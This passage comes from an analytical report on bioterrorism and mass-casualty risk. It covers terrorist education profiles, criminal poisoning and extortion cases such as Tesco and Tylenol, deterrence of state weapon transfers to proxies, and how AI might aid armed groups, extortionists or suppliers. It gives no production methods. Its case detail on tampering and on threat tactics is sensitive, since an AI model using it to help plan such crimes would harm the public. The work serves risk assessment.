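Many terrorists are well educated, which may seem to make these routes more likely. In the 2006 study of 79 jihadists by Bergen and Swati Pandey, all the masterminds of the five attacks had university degrees. Diego Gambetta, a sociologist, and Steffen Hertog, a political scientist, later examined 335 terrorists of various ideologies in their book *Engineers of Jihad*. Among those who had attended university, engineering was by far the most common subject.

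Gambetta and Hertog doubt that groups recruited engineers mainly for their technical skills, and they stress two other causes. In many Muslim countries, ambitious engineering graduates could not find the careers they expected and came to resent the governments they blamed. Engineering may also attract more people who dislike ambiguity and want a clear social order, traits that fit jihadist and far-right ideas better than left-wing ones. Engineers are indeed much rarer among left-wing extremists.

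Neither study found a similar excess of biologists. Bergen uses both studies to argue that militants are likely to understand parts of AI and synthetic biology, but an engineering degree is better preparation for AI than for synthetic biology. If engineers are overrepresented mainly because of frustrated careers, biologists could be too in a country that trains more of them than it can employ. If personality is more important, the finding may not apply to biologists at all.

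The studies also describe what share of terrorists are engineers. This is very different from the share of engineers who become terrorists, which is almost zero.

### Smuggling charges and evidence of intent

A criminal case against a scientist does not necessarily show that an insider was planning an attack. Beck (2026), in *The Rabbit Hole*, links recent arrests of researchers at American universities to official fears of agroterrorism, the use of disease against crops or livestock. In one case, which involved a University of Michigan laboratory, a Chinese researcher pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and lying to investigators, but prosecutors did not charge her with planning an attack.

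A smuggling charge concerns how material entered the country. Researchers may break import rules to save time or avoid paperwork, and may lie to the police only to hide that. Evidence of intent to attack would include a chosen target, threats, or contact with a violent group about using the material. The Gujarat charges allege such intent, but the smuggling cases should not be counted as attempted CBRN attacks. Even if used in an attack, a crop disease might cause great economic damage without killing anyone.

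### What AI adds for an expert

An insider has less to gain from AI than a novice. In Righetti's model, a strong AI laboratory assistant doubles the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%, but raises the share of science graduates who could do so elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. The share of those biologists who would try in a given year is about 0.3 per million with or without the assistant. If the FBI is right about Ivins, he already had the skill and the material, so better technical advice would have made little difference to him.

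AI could matter more to scientists whose expertise is not in the field an attack requires. Al-Qaeda attracted engineers and a nuclear scientist, and the Islamic State allegedly attracted a physician. Such people already know how to read technical papers, run a long project and notice when something has gone wrong, so advice in an unfamiliar field could help them more than it would help a novice. A group could then choose from many more of its educated members, though it would still need one who was willing.

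## Criminal motives of extortion, revenge and profit

Most people known to have used disease agents or toxins against others in the twentieth century had traditional criminal motives, according to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998, last revised 2001), a US National Defense University study of cases found in public sources. Carus counts offenders as criminals if they want something like revenge or money and have no larger ideological aim. If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, he also acted for private reasons.

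A blackmailer wants money, and a murderer usually wants a particular person dead. Killing more people gains them nothing and attracts more police attention, whereas someone who wants mass death has a reason to continue after the first victim.

### Carus's criminal cases

Carus examined 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180 that involved non-state actors. Criminals were responsible for 56 of these and terrorists for 27. He could not classify the other 97, almost all of them anthrax hoaxes, but thinks most would count as crimes if more were known about the people behind them.

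| Main aim | Criminal cases | Terrorist cases |
|---|---|---|
| Murdering particular people | 17 | 4 |
| Extortion | 13 | 0 |
| Frightening people | 9 | 6 |
| Disruption | 5 | 0 |
| Revenge | 3 | 0 |
| Harming crops or livestock | 2 | 1 |
| Mass murder | 0 | 4 |
| Making people ill without killing them | 0 | 2 |
| Political statement | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 7 | 9 |

None of the 56 criminal cases had mass murder as its known aim. In 29, the offender only made a threat or staged a hoax, and in 16 the offender used an agent. These crimes harmed 130 people, ten of whom died. The deadliest, in Japan in 1936, killed three people.

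Murderers who used biological agents chose them mainly because they hoped the death would look natural. This gave them a reason to kill very few people, since a cluster of unexplained deaths is much more likely to start an investigation.

The casualty figures are uncertain. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) uses a different database and reports 29 deaths and 31 injuries from eight criminal attacks between 1960 and 1999. Carus confirms only one death from those years, yet he attributes 66 infections to a single Japanese doctor in the 1960s, which is more than Tucker's total casualties for all eight attacks. The two researchers must have included quite different cases, but neither found a criminal who had killed large numbers of people with a biological agent.

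### Why extortion favours threats over attacks

An extortionist demands money in return for not carrying out a threat. The targeted company has to believe the threat, and the extortionist has to collect the payment without getting arrested. The extortionist also has to be able to do further harm, because the company has no reason to pay to prevent harm that has already happened.

An extortionist can make a threat believable without killing many people. A single tampered jar may be enough, and a baby food company may take even a weak threat seriously because the consequences of wrongly ignoring it are so serious. Collecting the money is harder because the extortionist has to stay in contact with the company, sometimes for months, and each message may give the police another lead. Killing many people would make the police search harder and would probably lead the company to withdraw the product,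 which would leave the extortionist with little to bargain over.

Carus's cases fit this reasoning. He confirmed 16 extortion cases, including three by people he couldn't classify, and the target was usually a food or grocery company. Only one of the extortionists, Michael Just, is known to have had a biological agent. He had a doctorate in microbiology and was convicted in 1996 of threatening to contaminate milk. The others may have been unable to get an agent, but they also had little need for one if a letter was enough.

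Extortion could still give someone a reason to acquire a weapon capable of killing thousands, because a government might pay more to prevent such an attack than a supermarket would pay to protect a product. The extortionist might not intend to use the weapon, but could lose control of it or use it in anger if the government refused to pay. Carus found no documented case of a terrorist group using biological agents to extort money. Several unidentified people combined demands for money with political demands, but he notes that the political demands may have been a cover.

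### The Tesco case

Nigel Wright, a farmer from Lincolnshire, began threatening the British supermarket chain Tesco in spring 2018. According to Jacques (2020), in *Farmer guilty of contaminating baby food in £1.5m blackmail plot*, he first demanded £750,000 in bitcoin. His demand eventually reached about £1.4 million. His threats included contaminating jars with salmonella and knives. TribLive reports that he was accused of running the plot in the name of farmers angry about milk prices, which would be another example of a cause used as cover.

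Wright made threats for well over a year with no known contamination. Then, in December 2019, a mother in Lockerbie found pieces of metal in food she was about to give her baby. Tesco recalled the product, and a family in Rochdale reported that they had thrown away two more contaminated jars. These discoveries made Wright's threat believable. According to *Case Law, R v Nigel Wright* (Wills, 2020), he also threatened to withhold the names of the stores where he had put contaminated food, to plant more, or both.

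Collecting the money helped to convict Wright. A police officer posing as a Tesco employee gave him an access code for £100,000 in bitcoin, and he had a copy of the code on a piece of paper when police arrested him in February 2020. They also found draft letters on his laptop and photographs he had taken of the jars. Wright claimed that others had forced him to do it, but the jury rejected this.

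The recall recovered 42,000 jars, and no babies were harmed. STV News' *Farmer who planted baby food laced with metal in Tesco jailed* reports that the trial judge compared Wright's actions to terrorism and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Three judges refused him permission to appeal in the Court of Appeal's *R v Nigel Wright* (2022).

The comparison with terrorism fits the fear Wright caused but not his motive. He was willing to risk injuring babies, and one could have been badly hurt. But he had threatened to use salmonella and was convicted of contaminating food with metal, so the threat was more alarming than anything he is known to have done.

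Tesco unsuccessfully asked the court to keep its name out of the trial. Other companies presumably want the same privacy, and one that paid an extortionist might never tell anyone. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent extortionists who failed and those whose product tampering forced a recall.

In a similar crime in 2026, someone put rat poison in jars of baby food made by the German company HiPP and reportedly demanded €2 million (Hubenko's *Austria* (2026)). Police recovered five jars in three countries before anyone ate from them, but had not found a sixth when Reuters published *Austrian police arrest man over poisoned baby food case* (2026). An expert concluded that the dose in one jar would have damaged a person's health without endangering their life (medianet's *Hipp-Rückruf* (2026)). That dose is consistent with an extortionist who wanted limited harm, but the person responsible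 may have misjudged it.

The suspect, a former HiPP employee, denies involvement. By mid-October he had left custody and prosecutors were expected to charge him, according to the German news report *Hipp-Erpressungsfall*. In Poland, prosecutors have charged a man with threatening to contaminate food unless he received a bitcoin ransom, according to Food Safety News' *Polish man faces court for food contamination threat* (2026). No court has convicted either man.

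### The Tylenol murders

The best-known product tampering case does not fit the usual pattern of extortion. In September and October 1982, at least seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkillers that someone had laced with cyanide. Nobody has been convicted of the murders, and the motive is still unknown.

After the deaths, James Lewis wrote to the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, and demanded $1 million to stop the killing. A court convicted him of extortion, and he spent about 12 years in custody. He died in 2023 without being charged with the poisonings.

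If Lewis was not the poisoner, he was trying to profit from someone else's murders, which made his threat believable without his having to kill anyone. If he was the poisoner, he killed before asking for anything and so gave up the chance to be paid for holding back. The poisoner may never have wanted money. The case is therefore weak evidence about what extortionists do, but it is strong evidence that one person with a simple poison can kill several strangers and escape punishment.

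Several more people died in copycat crimes after the first Tylenol poisonings, and Tucker links a peak in chemical hoaxes in 1986 to a second series. Biological hoaxes rose sharply in 1998 after the arrest of Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist links who had allegedly threatened to release anthrax in Las Vegas. His anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, but other people seem to have learned from the publicity that the word "anthrax" was enough to cause alarm.

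The FBI opened 181 investigations involving CBRN materials in 1998, compared with about a dozen a year before the late 1990s. About 80% of the incidents were hoaxes, but hoaxes can be very disruptive. Carus describes how a biological hoax at the Washington offices of B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation, shut down much of the city centre. Someone who wants to frighten people can therefore get much of the effect of an attack without acquiring a weapon.

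### Poisoners who accept other victims

Some criminals have a narrow aim but don't care who else gets hurt. In 1986 Stella Nickell, of Washington state, killed her husband for insurance money with cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Excedrin. A stranger, Sue Snow, also died after taking poisoned capsules. Prosecutors argued that Nickell had put bottles of poisoned capsules in shops so that her husband's death would look like the work of a random poisoner. On that account, Snow's death was useful to Nickell because it hid her motive.

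This kind of plan could kill more people than an ordinary murder, but the killer has no reason to want hundreds of victims. A few would be enough to hide which one was the target, and each extra death would increase the chance of arrest.

Revenge is less predictable because the person seeking it may blame a whole institution. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor described in Carus's study, was angry about his treatment during medical training and allegedly infected colleagues and patients with typhoid and dysentery. Carus also reports suggestions that he wanted cases for his research. Suzuki had an insider's training and access, and his case is the largest of Carus's confirmed criminal cases, with at least 66 victims.

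The Jerusalem Post's *Jerusalem man indicted for poisoning supermarket baby food on Jaffa Street* describes unproven charges that a man tampered with fruit and vegetable purée sold at two branches of a supermarket in May and June 2026. Five children went to hospital, allegedly because of the tampering.

### The Rajneeshee poisoning

The Rajneeshees, who gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning in 1984, are harder to classify. Carus counts them as terrorists because they were a cult with a political agenda, but they contaminated salad bars with the narrow aim of making residents of The Dalles, a town near their commune, too ill to vote. The plan did not require anyone to die, though about 45 people were hospitalized.

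Their attack accounts for 85% of all the casualties in Carus's confirmed cases, so a limited aim does not guarantee a small number of victims. Keeping enough voters at home to change an election means making many people ill. The group also had more relevant expertise than most extortionists, since a nurse led the work and a trained laboratory technician grew the bacteria.

The Rajneeshees also needed people to mistake the outbreak for ordinary food poisoning, whereas an extortionist has to tell the victim about the threat. A group with a similar aim might therefore avoid a lethal agent, because deaths would be more likely to attract investigators. But attackers can't be sure how ill each person will become, and in the Rajneeshees' case a more dangerous agent or frailer victims could have led to unintended deaths.

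### Suppliers with no wish to kill

Suppliers are an important exception to the rule that a criminal who wants money has no use for mass death. A supplier can sell a dangerous agent for profit without sharing the buyer's aims, and the sale can give a buyer who already intends an attack the capability to carry it out.

Carus describes two murders in which the person who wanted the victim dead relied on a doctor. In Russia in 1910, a Dr Pantchenko obtained a toxin from a research laboratory and used it to kill Patrick O'Brien de Lacy's brother-in-law. In India in 1933, Benoyendra Chandra Pandey had his brother murdered with plague bacteria that a doctor had grown. Each plot killed one person. The cases show that a specialist may be willing to help a murderer, but they are weak evidence of whether one would help kill thousands.

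A profit-seeking supplier has reason to refuse a buyer who wants mass death, because the buyer could be an undercover police officer and a massacre would lead investigators to look for the source. These risks only deter a supplier who knows or suspects the plan, and the buyer can claim to want something much smaller. In 1999, Tucker worried that scientists who had lost their jobs in the Soviet and South African weapons programmes might be available to terrorists. Non-state actors are known to have done very little sophisticated biological work since then, so few such deals can have produced a working weapon, though failed or secret ones would be hard to find.

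### Better bluffs or more attacks?

AI could plausibly help extortionists bluff. A chatbot can write a fluent letter with the right scientific vocabulary, so an extortionist who knows little microbiology could sound like an expert. An image generator can produce a photograph of a tampered product that doesn't exist.

But a convincing letter is weaker evidence of a real threat if anyone can write one. Suppose a company receives 100 threats, of which 20 are real, and AI doubles the number of hoaxes while the number of real threats stays the same. The share that are real falls from 20% to about 11%. The company may then stop taking letters seriously, and some extortionists may tamper with a product to prove they mean it. Better hoaxes could therefore lead to more real contamination, most of it probably on the scale of Wright's jars. Companies might instead keep reacting to every threat because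 ignoring a real one is too dangerous. Hoaxes would then continue to work, and companies would spend more responding to them.

Technical advice from AI would probably matter more to poisoners than to extortionists. Carus found only one case in which an offender with no known scientific or medical training used a biological agent. The offender was a prison inmate who killed a guard. If lack of skill has held other murderers back, AI could lead to more poisonings, but each would probably target few people. Suppliers are more worrying because a person with modest training who could make something dangerous with AI's help might sell it to a buyer who plans to kill many more people.

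There is very little evidence for any of this. Carus's cases end in 2000 and Wright's crimes ended before chatbots were widely used, so neither can show how AI affects these crimes. Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk does not cover extortionists who never mean to release anything. A useful test would compare threats received before and after chatbots became common, and record how many senders had actually tampered with anything. Police and companies hold most of the records needed, but a company that has paid a blackmailer has little reason to share them.

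## States and the transfer of weapons to proxies

States are the most capable actors because they have budgets and laboratories and control the police who might stop anyone else. Their programmes can survive failures that would end a terrorist group. A government could give terrorists a finished weapon, whereas a private supplier might sell them only a dangerous agent. If states were willing to arm terrorists, the terrorists' lack of skill would therefore offer much less protection.

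### What states have wanted from these weapons

Pakistan built nuclear weapons mainly to deter India, which has a much larger army and tested its first nuclear device in 1974. Iraq wanted chemical weapons for the battlefield and used them against Iranian troops in the 1980s. According to the radio station WQTY, US intelligence agencies believe Iran responded by starting its own chemical weapons programme in 1983.

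States have also used poisons for assassination. The Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov died in London in 1978 after someone stabbed him with a ricin-tipped umbrella. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that the killer almost certainly worked for the KGB or an allied intelligence service. A fourth purpose is repression, as in August 2013, when the Syrian government used sarin against rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, many of them civilians.

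Most of these purposes give a state no reason to share its weapons. Deterrence works only if the enemy knows who has the weapon, and an army can use its own weapons on a battlefield. A state that wants to assassinate someone without being blamed might hire an outsider, but it would need to hand over only enough poison to kill one person.

### The argument of Lieber and Press

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no rational leader would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon. They reason that doing so makes sense only if it hides where the weapon came from, since a leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly. Their argument therefore depends on whether a sponsor could stay anonymous.

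No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind other attacks. Their dataset covers more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. The overall rate below comes from Leah (2013), *Article Review 25*, a review of their article. The other two rates come from their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, and their blog post *The Sham of All Fears* (2013).

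| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45% |
| Attacks that killed 100 or more people | 73% |
| Attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major US ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments search harder for those responsible when more people have died. After a nuclear attack, governments would use every diplomatic, military and intelligence tool they had.

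Once investigators identified the group, there would be few possible sponsors. Most groups have just one or two state sponsors, and a leader would trust such a mission only to an experienced group with a long record of cooperation. Pakistan would not entrust its future to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran backs, and Iran would not rely on the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba. In 2013 Pakistan was also the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

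If a proxy attacked with a weapon supplied by a state, the victim would retaliate against that state, probably with enough force to destroy the regime. Lieber and Press doubt that Israel's leaders would spare Tehran after a Hezbollah attack just because they were not certain where the weapon came from.

The sponsor would also lose control of the weapon. The group might choose a different target or attack at the wrong time, and its members would have to keep the secret indefinitely. Leah adds that nuclear weapons bring power and prestige, which a state has little reason to give a group it wants to keep dependent. A sponsor can limit a group's power more easily by supplying conventional arms.

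The 97% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 37 attacks. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, though a sponsor would still have only a one-in-seven chance that nobody identified the group. A more serious problem is that terrorists often claim responsibility for their attacks, while a group protecting a sponsor would have reason to stay silent. Press replied to a reader that the United States had firmly identified al-Qaeda as responsible for the September 11 attacks well before it claimed them, but one example does not show how often investigators solve unclaimed attacks. The figures also cover only the identification of groups, so linking a group to its sponsor depends on reasoning about how leaders would choose a partner.

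### Does the argument hold for biological weapons?

Unlike a nuclear explosion, a deliberate disease outbreak may look natural. Oregon officials did not establish that the Rajneeshees had caused the 1984 food poisoning until about a year later, after the commune's leaders had fallen out. A biological attack would also have more possible suspects, because many more governments could produce a biological weapon than a nuclear one, and some individuals could produce a biological weapon too.

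The anthrax investigation took years and still left doubt about who sent the letters. The letters killed five people, too few for the category with the 97% rate. A deadlier attack might have produced a faster answer, but a high death toll does not guarantee one. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and CTC Sentinel notes that the debate over whether it came from a laboratory or an animal market remains unsettled.

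Part of the argument does apply to biological weapons. The Belfer Center brief says that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks through intercepted calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies, rather than by analysing the weapon. A state that gave a group a biological weapon would still have to talk to the group's members and trust them. If the FBI is right about Ivins, he worked alone and had no accomplices to inform on him. A plot between a state and a terrorist group would leave more for investigators to find.

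A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a leader would gain *G* from an attack and lose *C* if the victim identified the sponsor, which has probability *p*. Giving the weapon away pays only if

*G* > *p* × *C*

If *p* is 97%, a loss only slightly larger than the gain would deter the leader. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives an attribution rate of 40% for attacks that killed four people or fewer. At that rate, the loss would have to be two and a half times the gain. A leader who expected to lose the country would still hold back. The risk is greater if the leader thinks the victim would not retaliate without proof, because then the expected loss is smaller too.

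Deterrence is therefore weaker for biological weapons but probably still strong against an attack that kills thousands. It is weakest for a small attack that the victim might mistake for a crime or an accident. The sponsor would also have to worry about a contagious agent spreading to its own people.

### The fear of transfer and the Iraq war

Governments sometimes act without proof. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to al-Qaeda. Lieber and Press call this fear a core justification for the war. The fear had some basis, since Iraq had concealed weapons programmes in the 1980s. But the claims that it still had weapons came partly from unreliable defectors, and Saddam had neither the suspected weapons nor an alliance with al-Qaeda.

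The anthrax letters made the fear worse. According to CTC Sentinel, they convinced George W. Bush's administration that terrorists were using biological weapons in the United States, and Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit. If the FBI is right that an American government scientist sent the letters, that scientist helped create the fear that led to war with Iraq.

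The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 US service members. They also helped bring about the alliance the war was meant to prevent, as some of Saddam's former officials joined forces with al-Qaeda members. The group that emerged, al-Qaeda in Iraq, later used chlorine bombs.

Saddam's behaviour in the 1980s is the best evidence of whether he would have shared such weapons. Iraq then had chemical weapons and supported several terrorist groups, yet there is no good evidence that it gave the groups any. The 2003 war is not evidence either way, because he had no such weapons by then.

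The invasion should worry any leader who expects doubt about the evidence to prevent retaliation. But it may also weaken deterrence, because a state cannot be sure that restraint will protect it if powerful countries attack on false evidence.

### Collapsing states and rogue officials

Lieber and Press ask only whether a leader would choose to hand over a weapon. A terrorist group might also get one from an official acting without permission, or from a state that has lost control of its stocks. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* traced every route by which terrorists could acquire a nuclear weapon to a state's deliberate act or negligence. It counted nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. It identified Pakistan as a particular concern, which was expanding its arsenal and using terrorism as a tool of policy while radical Islamists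 tried to infiltrate its institutions.

A rogue official may have little to fear from retaliation against the country. Leah mentions the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. His known customers were governments, including Iran, Libya and North Korea. The case is therefore better evidence that nuclear technology can leave a country than that terrorists can buy it. Mahmood, the dismissed nuclear scientist who met bin Laden, brought him only a sketch.

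A government might also order a transfer and then blame a rogue officer. One reader of Lieber and Press raised this possibility, suspecting that part of the Pakistani state had sheltered bin Laden and noting that the United States punished Pakistan only mildly after finding him there. Press answered that no sane leader would bet the country's survival on an enemy believing such a story. That answer is convincing for a nuclear attack, but less so for a small chemical attack, after which the victim might want a reason to avoid war.

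By the time the Soviet Union was collapsing, US politicians had spent months planning how to secure its nuclear weapons. Stimson Center's *Another Nuclear Security Crisis* contrasts this with the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The attack was meant to encourage the overthrow of the government, but it was unclear whether anyone had planned how to secure nuclear, chemical and biological materials, or the people who knew how to use them, if the government fell. Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the level needed for a bomb.

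Iran's enriched uranium survived the air strikes of June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. The top US general told members of Congress that one underground store was too deep for the largest US conventional bombs to destroy. Iran International's *US weighed ground operation to seize Iran’s enriched uranium* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US military had plans for such an operation. A militia that stole the uranium would still be far from having a bomb, but might sell the material to another state.

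The threat of retaliation can give a functioning government a reason to guard its weapons carefully, though it cannot deter a government that no longer exists. The political scientist Graham Allison asked in 2008 whether leaders would do more to prevent theft if they expected to be held responsible for an attack with a stolen weapon. Judging from Lieber and Press's figures, leaders should expect investigators to trace such an attack.

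### Iran and its allies since February 2026

Iran supports armed groups in several countries, including Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq. For decades these groups helped deter direct attacks on Iran. *Iran's allied militias prove their value in Tehran's widening war* (Ebrahim, 2026) finds that they appear to be recovering after three difficult years. Iran therefore has a reason not to risk their destruction by giving them a weapon that might provoke overwhelming retaliation.

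Proxies still fight mainly with conventional weapons, and it can be hard to tell which group is responsible for an attack. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United States bombed militias in Iraq over drone attacks, even though the Houthis had claimed them. Officials later said the Houthis had helped the militias plan and carry out the attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran forging new ring of proxies to threaten US allies in Gulf* (2026).

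In the most serious recent allegation, *Iran developing plans for possible dirty bomb or chemical attack in DC* (Lillis, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reported on 16 November that Iran was developing options for attacking senior US officials in Washington with a chemical weapon or a dirty bomb, a type of radiological weapon. The CNN report's seven official sources did not describe an imminent attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *Iran potentially planning 'dirty bomb' attack in DC, US intelligence suggests*. One source said it was debatable whether Iran had people in place to carry out an attack, and the White House said there were no credible threats to the United States.

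Iran's mission to the United Nations rejected the allegations about chemical weapons as fabricated. Iran's foreign ministry compared US claims about chemical and biological weapons to the intelligence failures before the Iraq war (Benari, 2026, *Iran denies chemical weapons allegations*). On 24 November Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that Iran was developing chemical weapons (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Iran War Updates*). Iran's foreign minister denied this the next day. DeCamp thinks Israel is using the allegation to get the United States to resume full-scale bombing (2026, *Iran’s Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims*).

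Kasra Aarabi, a researcher at the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran, warns that Iran's Revolutionary Guards could pass chemical or biological weapons to proxies and secret cells abroad. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's chemical, biological weapons programs may pose global threat* reports that he bases his account of the chemical research on leaked documents from Iranian universities. Such documents could show what Iran was developing, but not that it intended to transfer weapons. Israel believes that Iran has already supplied drug-based chemical agents to Iraqi militias and to Syria's former government, WQTY reports. If the claim about the militias is true, a state has done what Lieber and Press argue against, though with a much less destructive weapon. Neither report offers public proof of a transfer.

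An earlier plot, to kill the Saudi ambassador at a Washington restaurant in 2011, is a reason not to dismiss the Washington allegation entirely. US intelligence agencies had long thought Iran was unlikely to attack inside the United States, but they changed their assessment after the plot, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The plot also shows the danger of relying on outsiders, because the man the plotters tried to hire was a US informant.

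War may weaken deterrence, because threats of retaliation mean less to a government that is already under attack and fears collapse. Lieber and Press would answer that a leader with nothing left to lose would attack directly rather than trust a proxy. The alleged Washington plan may have been for a direct attack of this kind, since the reports do not say that Iran would use an allied group.

### How AI capabilities might reach armed groups

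A state can make an armed group more dangerous without giving it a weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not wars between great powers. It models expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the severity of a successful attack, and considers three ways AI could raise these factors.

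Armed groups can gain skills and technology from conflict zones, either through fighters who travel there or through states that arm proxies. AI might also help these groups plan attacks, find partners and coordinate with them. Iran needed four decades to build its network of allies, and Kempkey and colleagues think AI might let another state build one faster.

Each cell in the table gives their judgement for the near term, then for the future, as AI improves. The terms come from a scale that British intelligence uses, on which "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

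| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from conflict zones | Unlikely; unlikely | Likely; highly likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility; likely | Realistic possibility; likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Low |

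These percentages are the chance that a factor rises at all, so an increase rated "highly likely" could still be tiny. Kempkey and colleagues also assume that armed groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI, but do not predict when.

The evidence for transfer so far concerns human skills. Ukraine reportedly sent the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators, though this help seems to have played only a modest role. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drone warfare. The rise came before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain it. These cases are good evidence that fighters can pass on practical knowledge, but drone training does not provide the microbiology needed for a biological attack.

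The prediction that transfer will not increase attempts is also doubtful. Kempkey and colleagues reason that new skills improve an attack without changing anyone's motives. But Righetti argues that people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. If that is true of groups too, a proxy given better technology and training might attempt an attack it would previously have dismissed as hopeless.

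Lieber and Press's form of deterrence would probably do little to stop a state from sharing AI. Only a few states can supply a nuclear weapon, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so investigators could not infer that a group had a state sponsor just because it had such a model. A government might also see much less risk in sharing software or sending an instructor than in handing over a bomb, especially if the group had not yet decided how to use the help.

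## Motives for and against contagious agents

Poisons, toxins and some disease agents, including anthrax, harm only people who come into contact with them. A contagious disease also harms people the attacker never reached, because each victim can infect others. Most violent actors have reasons to avoid contagious weapons, but those reasons are much weaker for some.

### Harm to the attacker's own side

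An organisation with supporters has the most obvious reason to avoid a contagious agent, because the disease could infect its own people, perhaps its members first. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, people working on such an agent would have to stop it from spreading within the terrorist group.

Religious belief can weaken this restraint. *Artificial Intelligence, Ebola, and the Rising Threat of Jihadi Bioterrorism*, an HSToday article by Steven Stalinsky of MEMRI, which monitors Middle Eastern media, describes a preacher on Hamas's television channel during the Covid-19 pandemic. He boasted that God had sent "just one soldier", the virus, against the United States and Israel, and claimed that it had left Palestinians largely unaffected, though it later killed thousands of them. Someone who expects God to spare the faithful won't be deterred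 by the risk to their own community.

An apocalyptic group may expect the same protection, or it may welcome its members' deaths unless, like RISE, it needs some of them to survive and rebuild the world. Righetti suggests that lone actors may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies and fewer people they consider their own. But even someone who hates society may not want to infect a parent or younger sister.

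A government that uses a contagious agent risks infecting its own population, and Covid-19 showed how hard it is to protect a whole population even with a vaccine, since many people refuse it. The Soviet biological programme still included contagious agents, so a state preparing for total war may accept a risk that it would reject in a smaller conflict.

### Control, delay and credit

Most organisations use violence to get something, so they usually need to be able to stop once they have it, and they could not stop an epidemic. This lack of control also makes contagious agents a poor fit for the way al-Qaeda's leaders describe weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, quotes a 2023 book by Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, who wrote that only possessing such weapons could deter its enemies and that their use would depend on what those enemies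 did. With a contagious agent, al-Qaeda could choose when to retaliate but not whom it harmed or how severely.

A state has a similar problem, and an outbreak that reached neutral countries could turn them into enemies. Uncontrolled spread may appeal to an apocalyptic group, but an outbreak can also die out early. Righetti estimates that about one release in five would grow into an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%, so such a group could not count on causing even an epidemic. An isolated individual with a grudge against particular people has little use for a weapon that may miss them and kill many others.

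Delay matters most to attackers who need a visible result. A bomb takes effect immediately, on a date the organisation chooses, whereas an outbreak might take weeks to attract attention. That is too slow for most battles, though a state might tolerate it in a long war. A patient cult could accept the delay unless its prophecy named a date. A suicidal individual might die before anyone noticed the outbreak. The delay also gives governments time to respond, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022) suggests that the speed of vaccine development during the pandemic might discourage some attackers.

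A deliberate outbreak may look natural, so an organisation that wanted credit would have to claim responsibility for it, including for any deaths among its own supporters. It can get some of the propaganda value from a natural outbreak instead. In 2020 *Balagh*, a magazine published by pro-al-Qaeda clerics in Syria, called the coronavirus "one of Allah's soldiers", according to HSToday.

Anonymity is less of a drawback for an apocalyptic group that wants to please God or fulfil a prophecy, and a state that fears retaliation may want it. An isolated individual who hoped for a school shooter's fame would not want anonymity, but one who only wanted people to die might be glad that nobody was looking for a culprit.

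### Moral and religious limits

Jihadist writers have removed much of the religious objection to weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch describes a book that Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 2020, shortly before his death. Al-Masri argued that "no weapon is exempt, even if it is prohibited by international law", and presented mass killing as just retaliation for American and Israeli conduct.

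Retaliation is an argument for harming an enemy, but it doesn't obviously justify spreading a disease that would also reach Muslim cities such as Cairo and Karachi. A group that wanted to use such a disease would have to argue that the deaths of very many Muslims were acceptable. Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd's 2003 ruling provided part of that argument by allowing attacks on places where some Muslims lived, but some Muslim deaths in an enemy city are much easier to justify than Muslim deaths everywhere.

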